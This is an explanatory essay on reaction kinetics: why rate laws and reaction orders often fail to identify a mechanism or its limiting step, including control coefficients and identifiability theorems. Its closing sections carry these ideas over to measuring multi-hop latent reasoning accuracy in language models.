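NO + O₂ ⇌ NO₃ (k₃ forwards, k₋₃ backwards)

NO₃ + NO → 2NO₂ (k₄, slow)

Here [NO₃] = (k₃/k₋₃)[NO][O₂], and

rate = k₄[NO₃][NO] = (k₃k₄/k₋₃)[NO]²[O₂]

The three rate laws have the same form and differ only in what the measured k stands for. In all three mechanisms, two NO molecules and one O₂ have come together by the end of the limiting step. The reaction orders give the number of each molecule but not the sequence in which they met.

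The equivalence depends on the intermediate falling apart much more often than it reacts. Without that assumption, the steady-state approximation gives two different laws:

through N₂O₂: rate = k₁k₂[NO]²[O₂] / (k₋₁ + k₂[O₂])

through NO₃: rate = k₃k₄[NO]²[O₂] / (k₋₃ + k₄[NO])

If the reaction goes through N₂O₂, the order in oxygen falls from 1 to 0 when there is enough oxygen. If it goes through NO₃, the order in nitric oxide falls from 2 to 1 when there is enough nitric oxide. If three molecules collide at once, neither order changes. The mechanisms therefore give the same rate law only over a limited range of concentrations, though a chemist may not be able to get outside that range.

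Chemists can also look for the intermediate. The University of Oxford's teaching pages *The Rates of Chemical Reactions* point out that finding N₂O₂ would support the route through it, but failing to find it might only mean that the detection method was not sensitive enough. The pages give this as the reason chemists have proposed many more mechanisms than they have established.

### Hydrogen and iodine

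Hydrogen and iodine form hydrogen iodide, H₂ + I₂ → 2HI, at a rate of k[H₂][I₂]. A collision between one molecule of each would give this rate law, and according to the University of Oxford, everyone assumed this mechanism for nearly 75 years.

A mechanism with iodine atoms gives the same law, as the University of Rhode Island's *Reaction Mechanisms* shows:

I₂ ⇌ 2I (fast, with equilibrium constant K)

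H₂ + 2I → 2HI (k, slow)

At equilibrium [I]² = K[I₂], so the rate is k[H₂][I]² = kK[H₂][I₂]. The slow step needs three particles to meet. The University of Oxford gives a version without this requirement, in which one iodine atom attaches to H₂ in a fast equilibrium to make H₂I, which then reacts with another iodine atom. The concentration of H₂I is proportional to [H₂][I], so the rate is again proportional to [H₂][I]², and hence to [H₂][I₂].

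Adding more iodine can't distinguish these mechanisms from the direct collision, because the square of the atom concentration always rises in proportion to the molecule concentration. In 1967 J. H. Sullivan used a lamp to split some of the iodine molecules, which changed the number of atoms relative to molecules. Tripling the atom concentration while hardly changing the molecule concentration should leave the rate almost unchanged if H₂ reacts with I₂ molecules, but raise it ninefold if H₂ reacts with two atoms. Sullivan found that the rate depended on the atom concentration. The University of Oxford explains that the simpler law is valid only because atoms and molecules are in rapid equilibrium when no light disturbs them.

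The experiment did not settle the whole mechanism. A three-particle collision and the route through H₂I both predict a rate proportional to [H₂][I]², with or without light. A version of the direct collision between H₂ and I₂ could also fit the results. Iodine molecules with almost enough energy to split may rapidly split into free atoms and re-form, so their number would rise with [I]² when the lamp is on. If only these energetic molecules react with H₂, the rate would still be proportional to [H₂][I]², even though free atoms do not react with H₂ themselves. Chemists continued to debate this possibility after 1967.

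### What an order cannot show

Some parts of a mechanism don't affect the reaction orders at any concentrations where the same step remains limiting. The clearest example is the steps after the limiting one. In the reaction of nitrogen dioxide with carbon monoxide, the formation of NO₃ limits the rate. NO₃ might then pass an oxygen atom to carbon monoxide in one collision, or the two might first form a short-lived compound that breaks up. As long as these later steps are fast, the rate is k[NO₂]² either way.

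The measured rate law also doesn't show the order in the solvent, because the solvent's concentration barely changes during the reaction, as with water in the breakdown of table sugar. The rate law would look the same whether the limiting step involved no water molecules, one or three. Diluting the water with another solvent would change its concentration, but it would also change how the mixture stabilises charged molecules, which can itself affect the rate.

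Even when the sequence of steps is known, the orders may not reveal which step limits the rate. Chemistry LibreTexts' *Rate Laws Do Not Imply Unique Mechanism* considers the sequence A + B ⇌ C → D, with B in large excess. The rate constants are k₁ for A + B → C, k₂ for C → A + B, and k₃ for C → D, and K = k₁/k₂. After any brief start-up period, D forms along an exponential curve in all of the following cases.

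| Conditions | Observed rate constant |
|---|---|
| C turns into D almost as soon as it forms, so the first step limits | k₁[B] |
| The first step is in equilibrium and C is scarce, so the last step limits | k₃K[B] |
| C is scarce, but no step is much slower than the others | k₁k₃[B]/(k₂ + k₃) |
| The first step is in equilibrium and C is plentiful | k₃K[B]/(1 + K[B]) |
| Nearly all of A turns into C at the start | k₃ |

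A chemist could recognise the last two cases by changing the amount of B, since their rate constants level off or don't change at all. The rate constants in the first three cases are all proportional to [B], so either step could be the limiting one when the reaction has an order of 1 in both A and B.

### Networks with identical equations

Much of this ambiguity arises because chemists can't see the intermediates. Craciun and Pantea (2007), in *Identifiability of chemical reaction networks*, proved that ambiguity can remain even if chemists could follow every substance perfectly and the reactions obeyed mass action exactly. A quantity is identifiable if ideal data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, and some rate constants are not identifiable.

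Their smallest example has one starting substance, A₀, which can split in three ways:

A₀ → 2A₁ (rate constant a)

A₀ → A₁ + A₂ (rate constant b)

A₀ → 2A₂ (rate constant c)

The concentrations change according to

d[A₀]/dt = −(a + b + c)[A₀]

d[A₁]/dt = (2a + b)[A₀]

d[A₂]/dt = (b + 2c)[A₀]

Suppose A₀ can split into 2A₁, A₁ + A₂, or 2A₂, with rate constants a, b, and c respectively. Suppose also that perfect data show A₀ disappearing at a rate of 9[A₀] and A₁ and A₂ each forming at a rate of 9[A₀]. The constants a = 1, b = 7, c = 1 fit these data, as do a = 4, b = 1, c = 4 and infinitely many other combinations. They all fit because one molecule splitting into 2A₁ and another splitting into 2A₂ have the same combined effect as two molecules splitting into A₁ + A₂.

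At its extremes, this gives two networks that have identical equations but no reaction in common. In one, every molecule of A₀ splits into A₁ + A₂, with b = 9. In the other, that reaction never happens, and a and c are both 4.5.

Craciun and Pantea also give a pair of networks with four substances. For every 18 molecules of A₀ that react in one network, 4 become A₁ + A₂, 3 become 2A₁ and 11 become 2A₃. In the other, 10 become A₁ + A₃, 2 become 2A₂ and 6 become 2A₃. Both networks produce 10 molecules of A₁, 4 of A₂ and 22 of A₃. Concentrations show how much of each product forms but not which products came from the same molecule.

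Their general result is that the rate constants of a known network are identifiable exactly when, among reactions with the same starting molecules, no reaction's net change is a weighted sum of the others. The three reactions above fail this condition because they change (A₀, A₁, A₂) by (−1, 2, 0), (−1, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 2), and the second change is the average of the other two. Removing A₀ → A₁ + A₂ would make the other two constants identifiable.

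Under Craciun and Pantea's theorem, two different networks can share equations only if their reactions begin from the same sets of molecules and can produce the same net change from each set. Szederkényi (2009), in *Comment on “identifiability of chemical reaction networks”*, found an exception in which the starting sets differ, which can happen, for example, if two reactions in one network cancel each other exactly.

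These results matter most when chemists know little in advance. Craciun and Pantea count 72 possible reactions among only three substances, with at most two molecules on each side of a reaction. They show how to shorten such a list without losing any possible behaviour, but no shortened list makes all the rate constants identifiable.

### Hidden substances, noise and unknown functions

Observing fewer substances can make identification harder, depending on which ones are observed. *Identifiability from a Few Species for a Class of Biochemical Reaction Networks* (Jeronimo, Pérez Millán and Solernó, 2018) illustrates this with the sequence X₁ + X₂ → X₃ → X₄, whose steps have rate constants k₁ and k₂. The reactants disappear at the rate k₁[X₁][X₂] regardless of the second step, so measuring them cannot reveal k₂. Measuring only the end product can reveal both constants, because it forms at the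 rate k₂[X₃], and the way this rate changes over time also depends on k₁.

The same idea works for much larger networks. Jeronimo and colleagues prove that measuring only the last product of a signalling cascade, a chain in which enzymes activate other enzymes, is enough to identify every rate constant. They give a procedure for recovering all 30 constants of a three-layer cascade. However, the network has to be known already and the data have to be free of noise. The proof also uses repeated derivatives of the product's concentration, and each derivative magnifies measurement error.

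Other networks lose information when a substance is hidden. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, give the example of two variables that influence each other:

dX₁/dt = −aX₁ + bX₂

dX₂/dt = cX₁ − dX₂

If only X₁ can be observed, even ideal data determine only two combinations of the four constants, a + d and ad − bc. For example, the constants could satisfy a = 1, d = 4 and bc = 2, or a = 2, d = 3 and bc = 4, and in both cases a + d = 5 and ad − bc = 2.

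Random fluctuations can sometimes distinguish networks that have the same rate law. They average out in a flask, but a living cell may contain so few copies of a molecule that the number fluctuates noticeably. In one of the two earlier networks in which A₀ splits, every molecule becomes A₁ + A₂, so the numbers of A₁ and A₂ rise together and stay equal. In the other, each molecule has an equal chance of becoming 2A₁ or 2A₂, so the averages are equal but the actual numbers drift apart. Faul, Hoessly and Xia (2025), in *Identifiability of SDEs for Reaction Networks*, derive the general conditions under which fluctuations make such networks distinguishable, and show that fluctuations distinguish Craciun and Pantea's four-substance pair.

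Fluctuations don't always distinguish mechanisms that share a rate law. In one of Faul and colleagues' examples, molecules of a substance S appear from outside in batches of one, two or three, and disappear one at a time. The batches arrive at rates of 4, 1 and 2 in one version and 1, 4 and 1 in the other. Average production is 12 in both, since 4×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 = 1×1 + 4×2 + 1×3. The contribution to the variance, which uses the squares of the batch sizes, is 26 in both. Faul and colleagues treat the number of molecules as a continuous quantity, and under that approximation the two versions are indistinguishable. Someone who could count single molecules could tell the versions apart by their batch sizes.

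All of these results assume mass action, which language models don't follow. Loman and colleagues study the case where the form of a step is unknown. Suppose a substance X promotes its own production at an unknown rate f(X) and decays at the rate dX, where d is also unknown. The data determine only the difference, f(X) − dX. If d is really 1, someone who believes it is 2 can add X to the production function and get the same curves from every starting point. When all the variables are visible, ideal data always determine the total rate of change but may not determine how it divides into parts.

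Knowing part of a system's structure can make it possible to infer the rest. Loman and colleagues also study two substances that activate each other and decay with the same constant, where the form of only one activation is known. Observing only the substance with the known activation law is enough to recover the unknown function and the decay constant. The hidden steps of a language model are more like unknown functions than mass-action reactions, so several circuits could produce the same behaviour.

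### Evidence from outside the rate law

Chemists often resolve these ambiguities with other kinds of experiment. The most direct is to detect an intermediate, usually by the light it absorbs. Chemistry LibreTexts' *Multiple Mechanisms are often Indistinguishable* recommends looking for an intermediate that only one of the proposed mechanisms could form. This matters because a substance can be present without being on the route to the product. Some catalysts, for example, pair up into an inactive form that might be easy to detect but only keeps catalyst out of the reaction.

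Chemists can sometimes trap an intermediate that is too short-lived to detect. They add a substance that reacts quickly with the suspected intermediate to give a recognisable new product. If this product appears but the starting material disappears no faster than before, the trapped intermediate probably forms during or after the limiting step. Trapping can therefore reveal steps that chemists couldn't infer from the reaction orders.

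Isotope substitution replaces an atom with a heavier or lighter version of the same element. Bonds to deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, usually break more slowly than bonds to ordinary hydrogen. If replacing hydrogen with deuterium slows a reaction a lot, the limiting step probably breaks that bond. Sullivan also applied this approach to the iodine reaction in *Deuterium Kinetic Isotope Effect in the Hydrogen-Iodine Reaction*. Isotopes can also serve as labels. When water splits an ester into an acid and an alcohol, the order in water doesn't show which product received the water's oxygen atom, but chemists can find out by using water that contains heavy oxygen.

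Stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, is another clue to the mechanism. Suppose a solvent molecule replaces X in a compound RX. The reaction looks first order in RX whether the solvent pushes X out or X leaves first, because the solvent's concentration is constant. If the solvent pushes X out from the opposite side, the arrangement around the carbon atom flips inside out. If X leaves first, the remaining fragment is flat and the solvent can attach to either side, so the product is usually a mixture of two mirror-image forms.

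Any of these methods can give a wrong answer, and chemists usually combine several. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are methods that read or alter its activations.

### A classifier for reaction mechanisms

Machine learning can extract more from the rate data before researchers turn to other experiments. Burés and Larrosa (2023), in *Organic reaction mechanism classification using machine learning*, trained a neural network to sort catalytic reactions into 20 classes of mechanism. The simplest class is the Michaelis–Menten mechanism. The others add complications, such as a catalyst that must be activated, pairs up or gradually stops working.

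Burés and Larrosa simulated all the training data by drawing rate constants at random from a range of ten orders of magnitude and calculating how the concentrations would change. They produced 5 million samples, each containing four runs of the same reaction. Three runs had different amounts of catalyst, and the fourth started with less reactant and some product already present. The network received the amounts of catalyst and the concentrations of reactant and product over time, but not the concentrations of intermediates.

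On 100,000 new simulated samples with six time points per run, the network's top prediction was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The right mechanism was almost always among its top three. When no single mechanism reached 99% probability, Burés and Larrosa also let the network return a group, adding candidates until their combined probability reached that level. By this more lenient measure, Chemistry World reports 38 mistakes in 100,000 samples. Accuracy was 99.6% with a realistic amount of noise and 83% with an extreme amount. Noise generally made the groups larger, so the network tolerates noise partly by giving less specific answers.

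The remaining confusion has a chemical explanation. Among samples where the network grouped three or more mechanisms, many correct first choices had a probability of only about 50%. These samples came mainly from two classes. In one, free catalyst meets a reactant molecule and becomes inactive. In the other, catalyst that has already bound a reactant molecule becomes inactive by itself. If binding is in equilibrium, the amount of bound catalyst is proportional to [catalyst][reactant], so both mechanisms predict the same rate of deactivation and no classifier could separate them.

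Leaving out some measurements also reduced accuracy. A version given only reactant concentrations, without the fourth run, was correct 83.9% of the time. Another, given only product concentrations, also without the fourth run and with less catalyst, was correct 77.9% of the time. When they could return groups of mechanisms, both still included the right one more than 99% of the time.

These scores depend on how Burés and Larrosa defined the classes. They excluded many simulations in which a mechanism's special feature made little difference. For instance, they included simulations of the paired-catalyst mechanism only if the pairs held more than 10% of the catalyst during the first half of the reaction. With fewer pairs, the reaction would look much like plain Michaelis–Menten. This is a sensible choice for a practical tool, but real reactions can fall outside these limits. The network also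 gave chemically reasonable answers for published experiments, although Larrosa told Chemistry World that the correct answers for those "cannot be known".

The greatest limitation is that the network has to divide its probability among the 20 classes, even if the true mechanism is not one of them. In *Joint Neural Posterior Estimation and Model Selection for Chemical Reaction Networks*, Esquivel, Campos-Gonzalez-Angulo and colleagues (2026) built a successor that also estimates rate constants, and they acknowledge that it has the same limitation. The successor was 94% accurate with three of Burés and Larrosa's mechanisms as candidates and 86% with four. The probabilities it assigned were within about 1% of its actual accuracy on average, but only for simulated reactions whose true mechanism was on the list.

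Esquivel and colleagues then analysed real measurements of an unwanted side reaction in which a compound loses its boron group. They considered three explanations for the loss of catalyst activity. The network gave 92% probability to an inhibitor attacking the catalyst and about 4% to each of the other two. The inhibitor therefore fits much better than the other candidates, but the 92% does not account for mechanisms outside these three. Most of the rate constants remained very uncertain because only the product had been measured.

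Other researchers have tried to do without a fixed list. In *Stoichiometrically-informed symbolic regression for extracting chemical reaction mechanisms from data*, Palma Banos, Kress and colleagues (2025) search possible mechanisms with an evolutionary algorithm and report excellent agreement with the true mechanisms in several test cases. In *Data-driven discovery of chemical reaction networks*, Reyes-Velazquez, Güttel and colleagues (2026) start from all the terms that mass action allows for reactions of up to two molecules. They keep the few terms needed to fit the data, then look for reactions that would produce them. Their method recovered the correct network for a simulated Michaelis–Menten reaction from six runs of 30 time points each. However, it needed the concentration of every substance, including the catalyst with reactant bound to it, the intermediate that chemists usually have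 to infer.

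## Is there always one limiting step, and does the order reveal it?

Once chemists have a mechanism they trust, they usually want to know which step limits the reaction, because speeding up any other step would be wasted effort. *Virtual transition states* (Williams, 2025) explains that when a reaction is in a steady state, every step in the sequence runs at the same net rate, so the limiting step can't be the slowest one, as textbooks often describe it.

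In the gas used earlier to illustrate Lindemann's mechanism, for example, at 30 kilopascals, 75 of every 100 molecules that gain enough energy to break up lose it again. The other 25 break up. The first step therefore has a net rate of 100 − 75 = 25, the same as the rate of the second step.

Looking for the smallest rate constant doesn't work either. Suppose A turns reversibly into a scarce intermediate B, which then turns into C:

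A ⇌ B (k₁ = 1 per second forwards, k₋₁ = 1,000 backwards)

B → C (k₂ = 10 per second)

The second step is the main limit on the rate, even though the first has the smaller forward constant. The steady-state rate is k₁k₂[A]/(k₋₁ + k₂), or about 0.0099[A]. Doubling k₂ raises this rate by 98%, while doubling both k₁ and k₋₁ raises it by only 0.5%, because nearly all the extra B turns back into A.

The same mistake is possible with real catalysts. *Requiem for the Rate-Determining Step in Complex Heterogeneous Catalytic Reactions?* (Murzin, 2020) discusses the oxidation of ethanol on gold. In calculations, the transfer of a hydrogen atom from ethanol to oxygen had the highest energy barrier of any step. But the reverse barrier was very low, so this step may be close to equilibrium and have little influence on the rate.

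### The control coefficient

A better approach is to ask how much the overall rate would change if one step became slightly faster. The control coefficient of step i is

C_i = ∂ ln(rate) / ∂ ln(speed of step i)

This is the percentage change in the overall rate when the forward and backward rate constants of step i both rise by 1%. Changing both by the same percentage keeps the step's equilibrium constant fixed. In the example above, the coefficients are k₂/(k₋₁ + k₂) = 0.01 for the first step and k₋₁/(k₋₁ + k₂) = 0.99 for the second.

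Several fields use this definition. DBK Group's *Control coefficients and rate-limiting steps* traces its use in metabolism to Kacser and Burns (1973) and Heinrich and Rapoport (1974). Biochemists usually speed up a step by adding more of the enzyme that catalyses it. In catalysis, Charles Campbell introduced the same quantity as the degree of rate control. *Connection between macroscopic kinetic measurables and the degree of rate control* (Jørgensen and Grönbeck, 2017) describes it as positive for steps that control the rate and negative for steps that inhibit it. The IUPAC Gold Book's *rate-controlling step* entry calls it a control factor and reserves "rate-controlling" for a step whose factor is much larger than any other.

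### Why the coefficients add up to one

The two coefficients above add up to 1, and Kacser and Burns and Heinrich and Rapoport showed that this holds for pathways of any length. DBK Group gives a short derivation of this summation theorem. Suppose every step becomes 1% faster. Each intermediate then forms 1% faster and disappears 1% faster, so its concentration stays the same and the overall rate rises by exactly 1%. For small changes, the effects of speeding up the steps one by one add together, so

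C₁ + C₂ + … + C_n = 1

The derivation assumes a steady state, and it assumes that whatever the experimenter changes speeds up each step in proportion. It also has to include every step. *The control of phenotype* (Bagheri-Chaichian, Hermisson and colleagues, 2002) argues that the theorem fails in pathways with a diffusion barrier or with enzymes that can saturate. The diffusion barrier is a missing step. Doubling every enzyme doesn't make molecules diffuse faster, so the coefficients add up to less than 1 unless diffusion has its own. Saturation is a weaker objection when changes are small, because twice as much of a saturated enzyme still works twice as fast. It is a stronger objection when changes are large, because the coefficients are slopes and can shift as an enzyme's amount changes.

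A single limiting step in the strict sense would have a coefficient of 1, and every other step would have a coefficient of 0. DBK Group considers this very improbable in metabolism. In most experiments, large increases in one enzyme did not produce equivalent increases in the pathway's output.

Control also shifts between steps when one of them gets faster. Kholodenko, Westerhoff and Brown (1994) prove in *Rate limitation within a single enzyme is directly related to enzyme intermediate levels* that if none of an enzyme's steps can run backwards, each step's control coefficient equals the share of the enzyme that is waiting to take that step. Suppose an enzyme spends 9 milliseconds of each cycle waiting for one step and 1 millisecond waiting for another, so the coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1. Making the first step ten times faster shortens the cycle from 10 milliseconds to 1.9. The rate rises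 about fivefold, and the first step's coefficient falls to 0.47, slightly below the other step's 0.53.

### Steps or states?

Some chemists would give up the idea of a limiting step. Kozuch and Martin (2011), in *The Rate-Determining Step is Dead. Long Live the Rate-Determining State!*, reviewed the competing definitions and concluded that only states determine the rate. These states are intermediates and transition states. A transition state is the highest-energy arrangement that molecules pass through during a step.

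In the reaction A ⇌ B → C, the rate can depend mainly on an energy gap that no single elementary step covers. In one example at room temperature, standard theory converts the rate constants into barriers of about 73 kilojoules per mole for the first step and 67 for the second. But B lies 17 above A, so the second transition state is 84 above A and 11 above the first transition state. The rate depends mainly on the gap of 84.

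In a catalytic cycle, the two states can be much further apart. Kozuch explains in Chemistry World's *Even if classic kinetics are correct, that doesn’t mean we can’t fix them* that most of the catalyst collects in one intermediate, while the transition state that matters may be on the opposite side of the cycle. Because many steps separate the two, he sees little sense in calling any one of them the determining step.

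According to *How to conceptualize catalytic cycles?* (Kozuch and Shaik, 2011), only the reactants and products that enter or leave between these two states speed up or slow down the reaction. A positive order would then mean that a reactant enters somewhere between the two states, a stretch of the cycle that may contain several steps.

The computational chemist Per-Ola Norrby defended the older term in a mailing-list discussion, proposing to measure each barrier from the lowest preceding point instead of the nearest intermediate. The "step" in the example then runs from A to the second transition state, with a barrier of 84, and the two approaches agree. In the same thread, Budyka (2018), in *RateDetermining State*, objected that a single state cannot define a rate because a rate needs two points. Kozuch agreed that both states are necessary. He also accepted Campbell's and IUPAC's definitions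 as correct, but said that they identify a transition state and leave out the intermediate. Stegelmann, Andreasen and Campbell, in *Degree of Rate Control*, extended the measure from steps to states, which brings in the intermediate.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call a step. Changing both rate constants of a step by the same percentage is equivalent to changing only the energy of its transition state, so the control coefficient is meaningful with either terminology.

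One step can dominate even when the energy gap is modest, because rates depend exponentially on energy. In the example, a gap of 11 kilojoules per mole gave the second step 99% of the control. Kozuch expects one pair of states to dominate in most cases, and Murzin still finds the idea of a single limiting step useful for simple mechanisms. When the energies are closer, the steps share control. For a two-step substitution reaction, Williams reports weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which play the same role as control coefficients. These weights change with the concentration of the incoming molecule, and control shifts from one step to the other over a roughly hundredfold range of concentration.

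### From orders to control coefficients

Measuring an order is much easier than speeding up a single step, so it would be convenient if we could calculate the control coefficient from the order. Relating the two also requires the elasticity ε_i, which is the percentage change in the speed of step i when an input rises by 1% and the intermediates are held fixed.

If a 1% rise in the input makes step i faster by ε_i per cent, the overall rate responds as if someone had sped up that step directly, and it changes by C_i × ε_i per cent. Adding the contributions from all the steps gives

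order = C₁ε₁ + C₂ε₂ + … + C_nε_n

In Lindemann's mechanism, the collision partner M takes part in both directions of the activation step, whose net speed is [M](k₁[A] − k₋₁[A*]). This is proportional to [M], so the elasticity is 1. The break-up of A* doesn't involve M, so its elasticity is 0. The order in M must therefore equal the control coefficient of activation:

order in M = C₁ × 1 + C₂ × 0 = k₂/(k₋₁[M] + k₂)

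We can check this at 30 kilopascals, where k₋₁[M] is three times k₂. The formula gives an order of 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25. Raising both rate constants of the activation step by 1% multiplies the rate by 1.01 × 4/(3.03 + 1) = 1.0025, a rise of 0.25%, so C₁ is also 0.25. Raising k₂ by 1% instead multiplies the rate by 1.01 × 4/(3 + 1.01) = 1.0075, so C₂ is 0.75, and C₁ and C₂ add up to 1.

If M is an inert gas held at constant pressure, the order in A is 1 whatever that pressure is, even though A also enters only through the activation step. With 1% more A, 101 molecules gain energy instead of 100, while 75 still lose it, so the net rate of activation rises from 25 to 26, or by 4%. The elasticity is therefore 4, and multiplying it by activation's control coefficient of 0.25 gives an order of 1. Someone who assumed that the order was the control coefficient would conclude that activation had all the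 control, when it had a quarter.

The formula also explains why the order in carbon monoxide revealed the limiting step in its reaction with nitrogen dioxide. Carbon monoxide acts only on the second step, with an elasticity of 1, so an order of 0 means that this step has no control over the overall rate.

With enzymes, too, it is easy to mistake an order for the control coefficient of a step. Kholodenko and colleagues point out that changing the substrate concentration measures the control coefficient of the rate constant for binding, whereas the control coefficient of the binding step also includes the effect of the reverse reaction. Suppose k₁[S] = 10, k₋₁ = 9 and k₂ = 1 per second. Half the enzyme is then free, so the order in substrate is 0.5. But the binding step has only 5% of the control, and product release has the other 95%.

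Jørgensen and Grönbeck derived a version of the formula for catalysts and tested it on a simulation of methane burning on palladium, with 32 elementary steps. As the temperature rose, the order in methane went from 0 to 1, closely following the control coefficient of the step in which methane attaches to the surface. The order in water rose only to 0.2 at low temperatures, where a step involving OH groups gained control. Each water molecule helps make two OH groups, so the number of OH groups grows with the square root of the water pressure, and even full control by that step would give an order of only one half. The derivation assumes that small changes in the rate constants don't affect how much of each substance is on the surface, but in the simulation the formula still matched the orders computed directly from the total rate. However, Jørgensen and Grönbeck knew all 32 steps in advance,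 and an experimenter who had only the orders would not.

### Oxygen in fuel cells

Recent work on fuel cells shows how much a conclusion can depend on this background knowledge. Fuel cells turn oxygen into water on the surface of a catalyst. *Confirmation of the rate-determining step for ORR in the high potential region* (2025) reports orders of 0.89 to 1.02 in oxygen and 0.05 to 0.12 in hydrogen ions on two platinum alloys. It presents these orders as conclusive evidence that the attachment of oxygen to the surface limits the rate.

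The orders count against a limiting step that needs a hydrogen ion. They don't rule out rapid, reversible attachment of oxygen to the surface followed by a slow transfer of an electron to it. That would also give an order of 1 in oxygen and 0 in hydrogen ions, as long as little oxygen was on the surface. The measurements also cover only voltages within 15 millivolts of the one at which no current flows.

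The Fritz Haber Institute's *Understanding Fuel Cell Catalysts* (2026) describes experiments on four catalysts over a wider range of voltages and at different oxygen pressures. The step that limited the rate changed with the voltage, and so did the catalyst's surface. The two sets of results are compatible if oxygen attachment is the main limit on the rate only near the starting voltage.

An order can also fail to reveal a factor that matters for designing a better catalyst. *Kinetic Analysis of the Oxygen Reduction Reaction on Metal Surfaces* presents a model of platinum that reproduces the order of 1 in oxygen. In the model, the rate depends both on how fast oxygen attaches and on the energy released or absorbed when OH on the surface turns into water. The order in oxygen doesn't show that this energy matters.

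### One input that acts on two steps

Even an experimenter who knows all the elasticities may be unable to find the limiting step, because one order can't determine two control coefficients. Murzin describes a reaction in which a ring-shaped molecule on a catalyst picks up one hydrogen molecule, then another, and then rearranges. At low pressures, the order in hydrogen can exceed 1 because the first addition is reversible. At high pressures, the order is 0 because molecules ready to rearrange cover the whole surface.

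The table illustrates what the order leaves out, using invented waiting times for two catalysts at the same hydrogen pressure. For simplicity, no step runs backwards.

| Catalyst | Wait for first hydrogen (ms) | Wait for second hydrogen (ms) | Wait to rearrange (ms) | Order in hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Y | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0.8 |

Both additions have an elasticity of 1, so the order is the sum of their control coefficients, which is 0.8 for both catalysts (0.7 + 0.1 for catalyst X and 0.1 + 0.7 for catalyst Y). Making the first addition almost instantaneous would cut the cycle from 10 milliseconds to about 3 with catalyst X, but only to about 9 with catalyst Y.

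Measuring the rate at more pressures wouldn't distinguish the two catalysts, because their rates are equal at every pressure. Doubling the hydrogen, for example, halves both waits, so the cycle falls from 10 milliseconds to 6 for either catalyst. The chemist would need different evidence, such as which form of the catalyst is most common. With catalyst X, 70% would be waiting for the first hydrogen.

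### What carries over to neural networks

The formula for the order follows from the chain rule from calculus, so it doesn't depend on chemistry. It would hold for a language model if we could describe each internal step by a number, such as its reliability, and if those numbers together determined the model's success. To find the order in an input, we would multiply how strongly the input affects each step by how strongly that step affects success, then add the results for all the steps.

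An experimenter who sees only inputs and outputs knows neither factor. Without mass action, nobody has a rule for which steps filler tokens affect. The tokens might help the model look up a fact, combine two facts or do something else. An extra hop may affect how the model reads the longer question as well as the lookups. An order can locate a limiting step only if the experimenter already knows which steps the input acts on and how strongly.

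No summation theorem is known to hold for the components of a network either. The chemical version relies on a steady flow through the steps, and success on a question is not a flow. If a model answers a three-hop question correctly only when three independent lookups all succeed, then

success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Raising any one of these probabilities by 1% raises success by 1%, so each lookup has a coefficient of 1 and they add up to 3. If the model instead has two independent circuits, each right 90% of the time, and needs only one to be right, it succeeds 99% of the time. Each circuit then has a coefficient of about 0.09, for a total of 0.18. In a simple unbranched pathway, the coefficients add up to 1, so a biochemist who measures 0.9 for one step knows that the other steps share the remaining 0.1. The coefficients in a network have no fixed total, so measuring one doesn't determine what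 the others add up to.

The three lookups also show that which step is limiting can depend on what counts as an equal improvement. Suppose two of them succeed 95% of the time and the third only 50%. Measured by success probability, all three have the same coefficient, so none stands out. If an equal improvement means 1% fewer failures, the weak lookup matters about 19 times as much as either of the others. The experimenter therefore has to choose a scale for improvements, as well as a measure of success, before asking which step is limiting.

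## What does the fall in accuracy with each added reasoning hop say about the steps inside?

If a chain of lookups works only when every lookup succeeds, and the lookups are independent, each added hop should reduce accuracy by a constant factor. An experimenter can check this from questions and answers alone, so the number of hops is a natural first input to vary.

### The simplest model

Suppose a question needs n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p. Then

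accuracy = pⁿ

ln(accuracy) = n × ln p

If each hop succeeds independently with probability p, log accuracy plotted against the number of hops n is a straight line with slope ln p, starting at 100% accuracy for zero hops. Accuracy decays exponentially with hops, as the concentration of a reactant does with time in a first-order reaction. Plotting log accuracy against log n, as one would to find a true reaction order, would give a curve.

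The steps need not be equally reliable. With one step at 0.9 and another at 0.5, accuracy is 45%. Improving either step by 1% still raises accuracy by 1%, but perfecting the first step would bring accuracy to only 50%, while perfecting the second would bring it to 90%. If this model is right, "limiting" can only mean the step with the most room to improve. The overall score isn't enough to identify that step, because two steps at 0.67 would also give 45%.

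### Building questions without shortcuts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) warn in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that tests of two-hop reasoning can mislead in two opposite ways. A language model may answer correctly without chaining facts, because its training text contained the answer to the combined question. It may also fail because the experiment is artificial.

They trained four language models on invented facts, such as whom Russ married and where Russ's wife was born. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly, but their immediate answers to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" were no better than chance. The simple model, with p = 1 for each hop, predicts 100% accuracy. However, the language models often succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was a real fact from their original training, so the failure does not extend to all two-hop questions.

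A later experiment used only real facts. Its questions start with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death. They then use that number to look up an entry in a list, such as US states in the order they joined the union or Nobel Prize winners by year. For example, a two-hop question could ask which state's place in that order matches neon's atomic number. Neon is element 10, and Virginia was the tenth state. Asking for that state's motto would add a third hop.

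The experimenter chose facts that were unlikely to appear together in training text and avoided descriptions that practically give away their subject, such as "17th US president" for Andrew Johnson. Each type of question had many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single lookups right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle, at least for that model.

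### Accuracy falls too fast

The table gives the scores for immediate answers. The prompts for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 also contained filler tokens, which raised their scores. The last column shows the lowest three-hop score that the simple model allows, given the two-hop score.

| Language model | Two hops | Three hops | Lowest three-hop score allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% | 46% |
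| Opus 4 | 31% | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The minimum takes account of heterogeneity, because some questions are surely easier than others. Suppose p varies from question to question but is the same for every hop within a question, and the two-hop and three-hop sets have the same mixture of easy and hard questions. A question with hop probability p contributes p² to the two-hop average and p³ to the three-hop average. Since p³ = (p²)^1.5, and a power above 1 gives a curve that bends upwards,

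average of p³ ≥ (average of p²)^1.5

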